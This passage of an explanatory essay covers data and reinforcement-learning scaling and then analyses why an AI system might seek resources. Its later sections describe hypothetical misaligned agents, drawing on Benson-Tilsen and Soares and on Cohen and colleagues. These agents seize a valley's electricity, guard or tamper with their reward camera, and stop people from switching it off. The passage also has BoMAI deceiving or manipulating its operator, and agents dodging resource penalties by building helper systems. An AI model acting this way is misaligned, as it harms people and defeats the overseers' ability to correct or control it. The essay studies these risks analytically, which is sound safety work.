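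| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Many large models, averaged | 3.17 |

The usual method would need about 5.17 times as much data to reach the last figure. The two lower losses are estimates for infinitely large models, but an actual group of five models performed as if it had 3.75 times as much data. That group had 35 parameters for every token, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter. Developers can evidently get by with much less data if they are willing to use enormous amounts of computing power.

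It is less clear how far this works for the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the saving to persist beyond that, while Qin and colleagues find that computing power becomes a worse substitute for fresh text as models and datasets grow. They studied different methods, so both could be right. Kim and colleagues also estimate that with unlimited data, all their methods would approach nearly the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. This suggests that better training lets a model reach a given loss with less data but doesn't reduce the lowest loss it can approach.

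Changing the type of model may help too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, get more out of repeated data than ordinary language models, which learn to predict text in order.

Such savings needn't reduce purchases by much. If a method makes each token as useful as 5.17 tokens were before, and b is 0.235, a developer who weighs the reduction in loss against the price of text should buy only about 27% less of it. The developer would still reach a lower loss than before, and more text would still have some value.

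### Generated and selected text

Language models can also write training text themselves. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day. Early evidence on training with such text was mixed. The training worked well in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Elsewhere, models trained repeatedly on other models' output could lose the variety of human writing, which researchers call model collapse.

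More recent experiments suggest that collapse depends on how developers use the generated text. Kim and colleagues tested two methods without collecting more human text. In the first, they trained a model, had it write new text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. The second model did better than the first. In the other, they trained one small model on text from a group of eight models, and the small model kept 83% of the benefit of averaging the eight.

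Rewriting web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers, has become another common method. Qin and colleagues review several studies of it. In one from 2024, it made pre-training about three times faster, and in one from 2025, a mixture with about 30% rewritten text made training five to ten times faster. The formula they fitted to their own experiments implies that rewriting helps models of up to about 600 million parameters when fresh text is scarce, but is ineffective from about 7 billion parameters. However, they used a fairly weak model for the rewriting, and a stronger one might have done better. A rewriting model also adds some of what it learned from its own training data, so the method partly reuses text that somebody else collected.

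Developers can also choose their text more carefully. Villalobos and colleagues expected little benefit from this. In one study they cite, removing the poorer documents helped less than tripling the amount of data, and in another, selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. Muennighoff and colleagues had similarly found that filtering helps mainly when the text is noisy. Newer research focuses on the mixture, using small training runs to predict which proportions of code, reference works and ordinary web pages will work best for a large model.

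The gains can be much larger when a developer wants one skill. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. By repeating the text and averaging eight models, they reached an average score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for the standard method using 73 billion tokens. For a specialised purpose, a developer may already have far more data than it needs.

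### What developers buy and what a system might seek

Developers now pay substantial sums for text they used to copy from the open web. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block the programs AI companies use to collect pages. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, Reddit receives about $60 million a year, and data accounts for up to 30% of the total cost of training some advanced models. So premise 3 still holds for at least some developers at today's prices, even though each addition to a large general dataset lowers the loss very little. It may hold only for particular kinds of text, since a company that pays for news archives may not want another trillion tokens of ordinary web pages.

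None of this shows whether a trained system will look for more text, since a model could reach a very low loss without any tendency to do so. The curves are also a poor guide to which data would be useful to a system that did look for more. Suppose a doctor asks an AI system when a certain patient last had a tetanus injection. Ten times as much web text in pre-training would hardly improve the answer, but one line in the hospital's records would settle it. Adding that line to the training set would make no detectable difference to the loss. A system can therefore have a strong reason to get one particular record even when additional general text would be almost useless to it.

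The distinction between the developer's data and the system's own may also become less clear. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn from observations and experiments at some point if they are to surpass human knowledge of the world. Such a model would gather some of its training data itself, and the curves for fixed collections of text don't predict how quickly its gains from more data would shrink.

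## What more reinforcement learning adds, and why small gains can matter

In reinforcement learning, a system produces its own training data by attempting tasks, so a developer can't run out of this data the way it might run out of web text. But each attempt takes computing power, and the system needs tasks that a person or a program can score.

In one common method, a model writes 16 solutions to the same maths problem. A program gives each solution 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training subtracts the average score from each one. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write solutions like the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As a model improves, more of its tasks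 become too easy to teach it anything, and the developer has to find harder ones.

Designing tasks by hand is slow, so developers have begun to automate it. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes "environments", each with one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. Spreading the same number of problems over more environments substantially improved the trained models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a project that turned existing code into more than 45,000 software environments. Its results improved "log-linearly", meaning that each doubling in scale added about as much as the one before. Returns therefore diminish here too, because each doubling takes twice as many new environments as the last.

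### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far such training can take a model. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised processor. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. They found that the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, follows

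R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the computing power used so far. A is the ceiling, M is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The table uses B = 2, which is close to the value they report for their best method.

| Computing power used | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
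|---|---|---|
| M/4 | 6% | |
| M/2 | 20% | 14 points |
| M | 50% | 30 points |
| 2M | 80% | 30 points |
| 4M | 94% | 14 points |
| 8M | 98% | 4 points |

A developer who stopped at M/4 might wrongly conclude that this kind of training hardly helps. One who reached 4M would have little reason to continue with the same model and problems.

In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling for their best method was 0.61, so even with unlimited computing power the model would fail about 39% of attempts at problems like these. But the ceiling depends on the method and the model. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model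 did better than the small one with a sixth of the computing power the small one used.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the data and the quality of the checker among the things that can raise the ceiling on a model's performance, while other choices mainly affect how quickly the model approaches it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with a lower pre-training loss consistently do better after reinforcement learning, so a small improvement in loss can be worth more to a developer than it looks when pre-training ends.

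According to the same paper, reliably estimating the ceiling requires very long training runs because the curve levels off so late. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a log-linear formula with no ceiling fits the available range about as well. Forecasts from both formulas were reliable up to about twice the computing power in maths, but less reliable in coding and planning.

How much training a developer should buy depends heavily on which formula is right. By the earlier stopping rule, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing power multiplies demand by 100 if the log-linear formula is right, but by less than 5 near the top of the S-shaped curve with B = 2.

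### How much computing power a gain takes

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on computing power. He compares two graphs of scores on AIME, an American maths competition. OpenAI published them in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Giving the trained model 100 times as much computing power to think about each problem raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training. A later graph for o1 and its successor o3 supports this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

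Such increases were feasible because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1% of the computing power used in pre-training to 10%, which raises the total for training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. Once reinforcement learning uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and that one or two more improvements that required little extra computing power might remain.

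AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, suggests a reason for the poor returns. Late in pre-training, each token still gives a model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a score of right or wrong gives it at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, however long. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 bits per token for an attempt of a million. The score averages a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, the average is 0.47 bits.

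The low information per token in reinforcement learning does not by itself explain why increases in computing power would bring smaller gains than in pre-training. If reinforcement learning always gave a ten-thousandth as much information per token as pre-training, it would need 10,000 times as much computing power to reach any given level, but a hundredfold increase from there could still bring as large a gain as in pre-training. The gains shrink only if the information per token keeps falling. That may well happen, because models write longer solutions as they take on harder tasks. If solution length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much computing power allows only 10 times as many steps.

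Bits also differ in value, as Ord's essay acknowledges. This is the main reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post. Most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to any particular task, while the score concerns only the task. According to the post, reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be practically impossible in pre-training. But the post also says this works only when the model already succeeds some of the time, so reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model language from nothing.

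Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions Ord's figures because they rest on a few data points from two models, and methods have probably improved since. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the curve for the best method was more than twice as steep as that for an older one. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. For example, scoring about 27% on the maths test FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost.

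Ord's factor of 10,000 is therefore best read as a rough estimate for o1 and o3. If Epoch AI's objections are right, the next improvement could take much less compute than he expects, but they don't show that returns have stopped diminishing. The safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that better environments will speed up progress, and expects progress to continue at a reasonably steady rate.

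### Small errors and long tasks

All these curves measure how often a model gets a question right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this is a misleading measure of what more training is worth, because useful work often consists of many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The length of task that a model completes half the time is then

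H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |
| 99.999% | about 69,000 | 99% |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the tasks the model can complete half the time about ten times as long. This length, H, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so each halving of the error rate roughly doubles it.

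Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, was getting the total right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably longer than smaller ones, and the improvement with size didn't seem to be shrinking, though the researchers tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

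They also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these results would imply success rates per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, which would be hard to distinguish on a test with one step per question.

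Newer models show the same effect on more realistic work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computing tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates fell to 47% and 16%. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) similarly finds that leading models often make substantial progress on long tasks but fail to complete them.

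### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that an error in one step doesn't affect the next, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for the calculation, and their experiments contradict the first two. When they inserted wrong totals into a model's record of its earlier answers, the model made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models still had this problem. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before answering didn't, so such training may improve performance on long tasks in a way that scores on single questions don't measure.

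*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the figure of 69 steps only a baseline. A model with a 1% error rate that notices and repairs half of its mistakes would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 138 steps. Another model might have a 99% chance of understanding a task and get every step right if it does. Its success rate on any given step would also be 99%, but it would complete 99% of tasks of any length, so better accuracy would help it no more on long tasks than on short ones. However, the paper cites a study of 2,518 attempts by AI agents in which they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

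Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a person, which has much the same effect as a constant error rate per step. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. The paper argues that comparing different tasks can't show whether it does. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, and the average among the tasks still running is about 2.2%, although no task has become easier.

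A model can become more accurate on single steps and still do worse on long tasks. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model that predicts what will happen next in a simulated world and uses its predictions to plan. The versions had single-step errors of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, and their long plans succeeded 80%, 14% and 26% of the time. They also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so accuracy may not have caused the difference in success. Still, a developer who chose the version with the smallest error would have got one whose long plans succeeded 26% of the time instead of 80%.

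### Progress since 2024

Trends in overall ability might show whether extra training still improves AI systems. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024. In a September 2026 analysis, it put the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Returns can fall even while progress of this kind stays steady, because developers have been using far more resources each year. Computing power for pre-training has grown about fourfold a year, and Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of computing power and uses four times as much each year, while the index rises by 15 points a year. The first 15 points take 3 extra units, the next 15 take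 12, and the next 15 take 48. Each extra unit brings a quarter of the improvement it brought the year before, but the index plotted by year is still a straight line.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. The figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, and later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at about four months. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Nobody can therefore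 tell from this measure whether the trend has continued since.

Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, faster than computing power for pre-training has grown. By this measure, the return on each unit of computing power may have risen. But developers also improved their methods, made more environments and let their models think for longer, and METR's figures don't show how much each of these contributed. The index and the time horizons are compatible, because a model may need to be only slightly more accurate to complete much longer tasks. In the simple formula, a model that succeeds on 99% of steps needs to reach only about 99.9% to complete tasks eight times as long.

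### Paying for longer tasks

The step calculation shows why a flattening error curve is not necessarily evidence against premise 3, that the gain from more data goes on exceeding the cost. Suppose a model's error rate per step is proportional to 1/n^0.28, where n is the amount of training data. Doubling the data then reduces the error rate by about 18% and so increases the length of task the model can complete by about 21%, however much data the developer already has.

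Returns per unit still diminish, because the next 21% takes twice as much extra data. But demand responds more strongly to price than in the earlier example, where the buyer valued each reduction in error equally. There, a hundredfold fall in the price of data multiplied demand by 36, so total spending fell. If the developer values each extra step equally, the same fall multiplies demand by about 600, and spending rises sixfold. Cheaper data could then increase the strain on electricity, land and equipment rather than reduce it.

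This example assumes that more data can push the error rate as close to zero as the developer likes. If one step in a thousand would fail however much data the model had, the longest task it could complete half the time would be about 693 steps, and demand would eventually level off. The exponent 0.28 comes from measurements of pre-training loss, and nobody has shown that errors per step in long tasks follow the same curve.

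The same arithmetic applies to a trained system that gathers data for its own goal. Suppose the rainfall system plans to build a network of stations, which takes 1,000 steps, and additional records would cut its errors from one step in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Its chance of completing the network would rise from 37% to 90%. For a single-step job, the same records would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. A further tenfold cut in errors would add only about 9 points for the network, so the system would keep finding large gains only if it moved on to longer projects. It might do just as well without the records if it could find and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes.

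## How seeking data could take what people need

Copying a file doesn't take it away from its owner, so a system could copy every public record, such as rainfall totals, without leaving anyone with less. This is the best reason to doubt premise 4, that getting the data requires things people need or acts they object to. Some data, such as passwords and trade secrets, does lose its value when other people have it.

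Seeking data can harm people in four ways. A system may need energy, chips and land to process the data. It may want data that people keep private. It may have to experiment on people or their surroundings to produce data that doesn't exist yet. And it may try to hold on to the source or channel its data comes from.

Suppose the rainfall system covers a wheat field with solar panels to power a larger computer. Even if all the records on the computer are copies, nobody can grow wheat in the field any more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours. The plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about ten times that much energy.

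Air-pressure readings from phones help with weather forecasting only if each reading comes with its time and location. From a few weeks of these records, an AI system could also work out where a phone's owner sleeps and whether she has been visiting a clinic. She would still have her phone and everything on it, but she would no longer control who knows these things about her.

Experiments on people have been part of reinforcement learning since its origin. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the pathologist William Thompson was the first to consider, in 1933, how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a series of patients to cure the most. Suppose one treatment cures 70% of patients and the other 50%. A trial that gives each to 50 people will cure about 10 fewer than if all 100 had received the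 better one, but it could lead to 200,000 more cures among a million later patients. A system that counted only cures would run the trial whether or not the 100 patients agreed to it.

A system may also have an incentive to keep its existing sources of data. If a farmer plans to plough the field where a weather station stands, the rainfall system would have an incentive to stop him. Even a system driven only by curiosity needs its source to continue. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Atari games, where avoiding virtual death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

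### A model of taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model to study when an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about. They divide the world into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and takes one action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. An action may use up resources, return them, or add new ones to the pool. Regions affect each other only through this pool.

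The agent's utility depends on the state s of each region when it stops acting, and the regions' contributions simply add up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the possible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in, so we might expect it to leave that region alone.

Suppose people live in region i. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions there that adds something to the agent's pool and gives back everything it borrows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but eventually returns more. Their formal definition is stricter and requires the agent to have its resources back after every step, so the example fits only if a single step lasts until the panels have returned the energy used to make them.

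Their lemma is about a plan that takes nothing from region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the plan leaves idle. The agent can then add the cheap lunch to its plan without changing its utility. If the original plan was the best available, the new plan is equally good, and the model doesn't determine which one the agent will choose.

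The main theorem gives a condition under which the agent gains by taking resources from a region. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources for a plan that gets more than u from the other regions, then every optimal plan takes something from region i. This is because a plan that takes nothing from region i gets at most u from the other regions, and region i contributes the same utility whatever happens there. Such a plan is therefore worse than the one with the cheap lunch.

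Suppose the rainfall system forecasts 80% of days correctly without a valley's electricity and 83% with it. If the system is indifferent to the valley, all its best plans use that electricity. If the electricity would leave its score at 80%, the lemma applies instead, and plans with and without the electricity are equally good.

The theorem also extends to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the state of the valley can change the system's utility by at most 2 points, the 3-point gain still guarantees that the system takes something. If the valley can change its utility by 5 points, the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and whether the system takes anything depends on how much the plan would damage what it values there.

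Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which the agent takes much more. Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but may value them more in some regions than in others. Suppose people live in a region that starts as 1010, which is how they like it, and the only other region starts as 0000. Each 1 in the other region is worth 1 point to the agent. The table shows the result of the best plan for each of three agents, with X marking a burned cell.

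| Value to the agent of a 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 0.1 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 10 | 1111 | XXX1 |

An agent that cares little about the people's region uses up its resources, and one that cares a lot rearranges it to suit its own goals, so neither leaves it as 1010, the pattern people want. To keep that pattern, people would need the agent to value the region as they do, which is much harder to arrange than making it care about the region in some way.

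### What the model leaves out

The theorem covers harmless as well as harmful taking, so it doesn't show that anybody ends up with less. In this model, copying a hospital's records counts as taking something from the hospital's region, and so does putting a solar panel on an unused roof. The toy world gives a more alarming result because the only way to get energy there is to destroy something.

The model also leaves out the value of information. The agent knows in advance what every action will do, so it has nothing to learn. A dataset can matter to it only by making new actions possible, as a tool does. The theorem therefore gives stronger support to the claim that agents would take energy, chips and land than to the claim that they would seek data. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a perfect maximiser would have to be more or less omniscient, and that a limited system might never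 find the plans their theorem describes. They suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal other incentives, such as a need for computing power or for mathematical facts that are hard to work out.

Utility in the model depends only on the final state. The model therefore can't represent an agent that would refuse to steal whatever it could do with the proceeds, unless the final state includes a record of the theft. Delay doesn't matter either, so a gain that takes a thousand years to arrive counts as much as an immediate one. The model thus assumes premise 1, that the system pursues a lasting goal that reaches beyond its task.

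Most importantly, the model leaves out opponents. People appear in it only as part of a region whose reactions the agent can predict. If the valley's residents would cut off the system's power when they noticed the missing electricity, taking that electricity would leave the system with fewer resources, so it wouldn't be a "cheap lunch". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that acquiring real resources takes time and may provoke a response. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trading with people might be the easiest way for a machine to get resources, as long as it isn't much more powerful than they are.

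They also answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt can still gain from collecting it on Earth. It would leave the Earth alone only if the Earth's resources took more effort to get than they were worth. This is a good reply if the agent can always put more resources to use, as premise 3 assumes.

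In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how formal results, including this model, bear on existential risk. The theorem alone has little bearing on that risk, because a single solar panel on a roof would satisfy its conclusion. To conclude that a catastrophe would follow, we also have to assume that an agent keeps finding uses for more resources and that people can't stop it.

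### An agent that guards its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that we could make an agent safe by capping its reward so that it eventually has nothing left to gain.

They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads, because the two have always been the same. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When the reward matches the paper, the agent learns that only the number the camera reads matters. It then tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever, and the state of the world no longer affects its reward.

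The same thing could happen to the rainfall system if the company rewarded it whenever a rain gauge agreed with its forecast. It could forecast rain on a dry day, pour water into the gauge, and see whether it still got the reward. If so, it would have a reason to control the gauge and keep everyone else away. In both cases, a small experiment to get information could lead to a much larger effort to guard the channel that delivers the reward.

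The argument has six assumptions. Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* estimates the chance that each will fail for a substantial share of very advanced agents that plan for the long term. The estimates apply to agents whose developers aren't deliberately trying to avoid the problem.

| Assumption | Chance of failure | Share of agents for which it fails |
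|---|---|---|
| The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes | 10% | At least 5% |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40% | At least 40% |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward depends on the signal | 25% | At least 35% |
| It can test this idea without giving up much | 30% | At least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% | At least 10% |
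| It can beat weaker agents in a contest, if winning is possible | 5% | At least 1% |

Cohen describes these figures as deliberately optimistic. After allowing for the chance that governments or others stop such agents, he still gets at least a 39% chance of an existential catastrophe. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and no experiment supports them. The assumptions are useful mainly because they show where a design could make the argument fail. For example, Cohen thinks an agent that had only seen chessboards would probably be strongly biased towards believing its reward comes from winning at chess.

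### Why a maximum reward may not be enough

Once the camera detects a 1, the agent can't get a higher reward, but it can make the reward more secure. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen expects such an agent to use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against the remote possibility of a comet hitting its sensors.

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the camera survives and 0 if it doesn't. The risk of failure starts at 8%, and each unit of effort halves it.

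| Units of effort | Remaining risk | Reduction from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | |
| 1 | 4% | 4 points |
| 2 | 2% | 2 points |
| 3 | 1% | 1 point |
| 10 | 0.0078% | 0.0078 points |
| 20 | 0.0000076% | 0.0000076 points |

The gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. An agent with any other use for its energy would have stopped by the twentieth unit, but this agent has no other use for it, so it would continue for even the smallest gain.

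Even a very small penalty on effort would make the agent stop seeking more data. If each unit of effort reduced its utility by 0.001, the agent would use six units. If the penalty were a million times smaller, it would still use only 26.

Fear of retaliation can work in the same way. After ten units, no amount of extra energy can reduce the risk by more than 0.0078 percentage points. If seizing a town's power station had a 0.01% chance of getting the camera destroyed, the agent would do better to leave it alone. However, people may be one of the main risks to the camera. If the town's residents had a 1% chance of switching the camera off, the agent would gain much more from making sure they couldn't than from extra energy. Whether the agent would try depends on how likely it was to win, so the sixth assumption is crucial to the argument.

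The example also assumes that total utility has a limit, which a maximum reward doesn't guarantee. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every year the camera works. If the camera has a 1% chance of failing each year, it will last 100 years on average. Halving the risk raises this to 200 years, and halving it again raises it to 400. An agent that adds up its rewards over an unlimited future therefore gains more from each halving than from the one before. Its total reward would have a limit only if its future were limited or it gave much less weight to later years.

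### Would a trained agent want reward?

The main objection is that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want them. The game-playing agent that ran past its coin is an example. Critics also point out that people don't generally devote their lives to maximising dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system.

Cohen replies that people aren't purely products of reinforcement learning, because evolution also gave them innate desires. He adds that a system can't do some tasks well without deliberately seeking reward. Suppose it has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out from its rewards what counts as success in each game. Cohen argues that a system that had learned to do this would find that the same strategy works elsewhere.

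He considers this decisive, but it shows only that a capable system must be able to pursue reward when a task calls for it. A person can learn the scoring of a new game and try hard to win without caring about the score the next day. Similarly, a system could treat reward as evidence of what a task requires without making reward its final goal. Nobody knows whether very advanced training would produce a system like that or one whose final goal is reward.

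A developer might also try to avoid the problem by telling the agent in words to make the world better. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says there is no clear way to turn that instruction into a program that chooses actions accordingly. His answer is weaker now that language models routinely follow written instructions, but their doing so in ordinary use doesn't prove what a much more capable system would do.

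### Short horizons

An agent that cares only about the near future has little use for resources that take a long time to become useful. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and after that it can't earn any more reward for that episode.

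BoMAI also has a limited need to explore. It can ask a human mentor to choose its actions for an episode, and it is more likely to ask when it expects to gain more information. Its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so the probability that it asks falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

However, BoMAI might adopt an explanation of the world in which its reward depends on what is stored in the computer's memory, and in which it could trick the operator into having someone tamper with that memory after the door opens. To prevent this, the design penalises explanations that need a lot of memory during an episode. An explanation that includes events outside the room should need more memory than one that covers only the room. If this is always true of sufficiently accurate explanations, and the penalty is severe enough,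 BoMAI will probably end up with a harmless explanation and keep it.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents the result as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. The result has serious limits. No real computer could run BoMAI, and the guarantee applies only eventually, so it doesn't rule out dangerous beliefs early on. The assumption about memory has only modest empirical support. Among programs that scored above the median on a set of standard test tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. BoMAI might also deceive its operator, because it is rewarded for answers that seem convincing. The designers think people could correct this by trial and error because the deception wouldn't be catastrophic.

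Many developers would reject the design because they want systems that can carry out long projects, such as building a network of weather stations.

### Limited optimisation

Another approach is to build a system that "satisfices", which means it accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon suggested such agents in 1956. A rainfall system that needed to get only 80% of days right could stop once it reached that level. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a satisficer might also reach its target by building a powerful agent that maximises, because that plan would be good enough too.

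A "quantiliser", which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, stays closer to human behaviour. It models what people would do and chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of those actions. If people would take some disastrous action once in a million times, the quantiliser would take it at most once in 10,000 times. This protection depends on how well the model predicts people. In an unfamiliar situation, its predictions may be so uncertain that they give substantial probability to many strange actions, some of which could be effective and harmful. Cohen also worries that staying close to human behaviour would limit how capable such a system could become, which would give developers a reason to loosen the restriction.

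### A cost on resource use

A developer could also subtract points for every unit of energy, land or computing time that a system uses. This works only if the penalty covers all the resource use the system causes, including use by others. If the rainfall system loses points only for the electricity on its own meter, it might persuade someone else to run its calculations, or build a second system whose consumption doesn't count.

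Cohen makes a similar objection to broader penalties for changing the world. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping it possible to return to a safe state, such as its starting state. Cohen replies that control over the world would help the agent keep that possible. Turner and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the agent's own power to affect the world quickly. Cohen argues that the agent could avoid this penalty by creating a helper that takes over the world while keeping the agent's own power constant.

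These objections assume an agent clever enough to build such a helper and free to do so. For a less capable system, an ordinary budget that outsiders can check may be enough. The developer would still have to set a price high enough that the system doesn't risk taking electricity the town needs, but low enough that it still builds the weather stations the company wants.

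## Whether such a system would fight or cooperate

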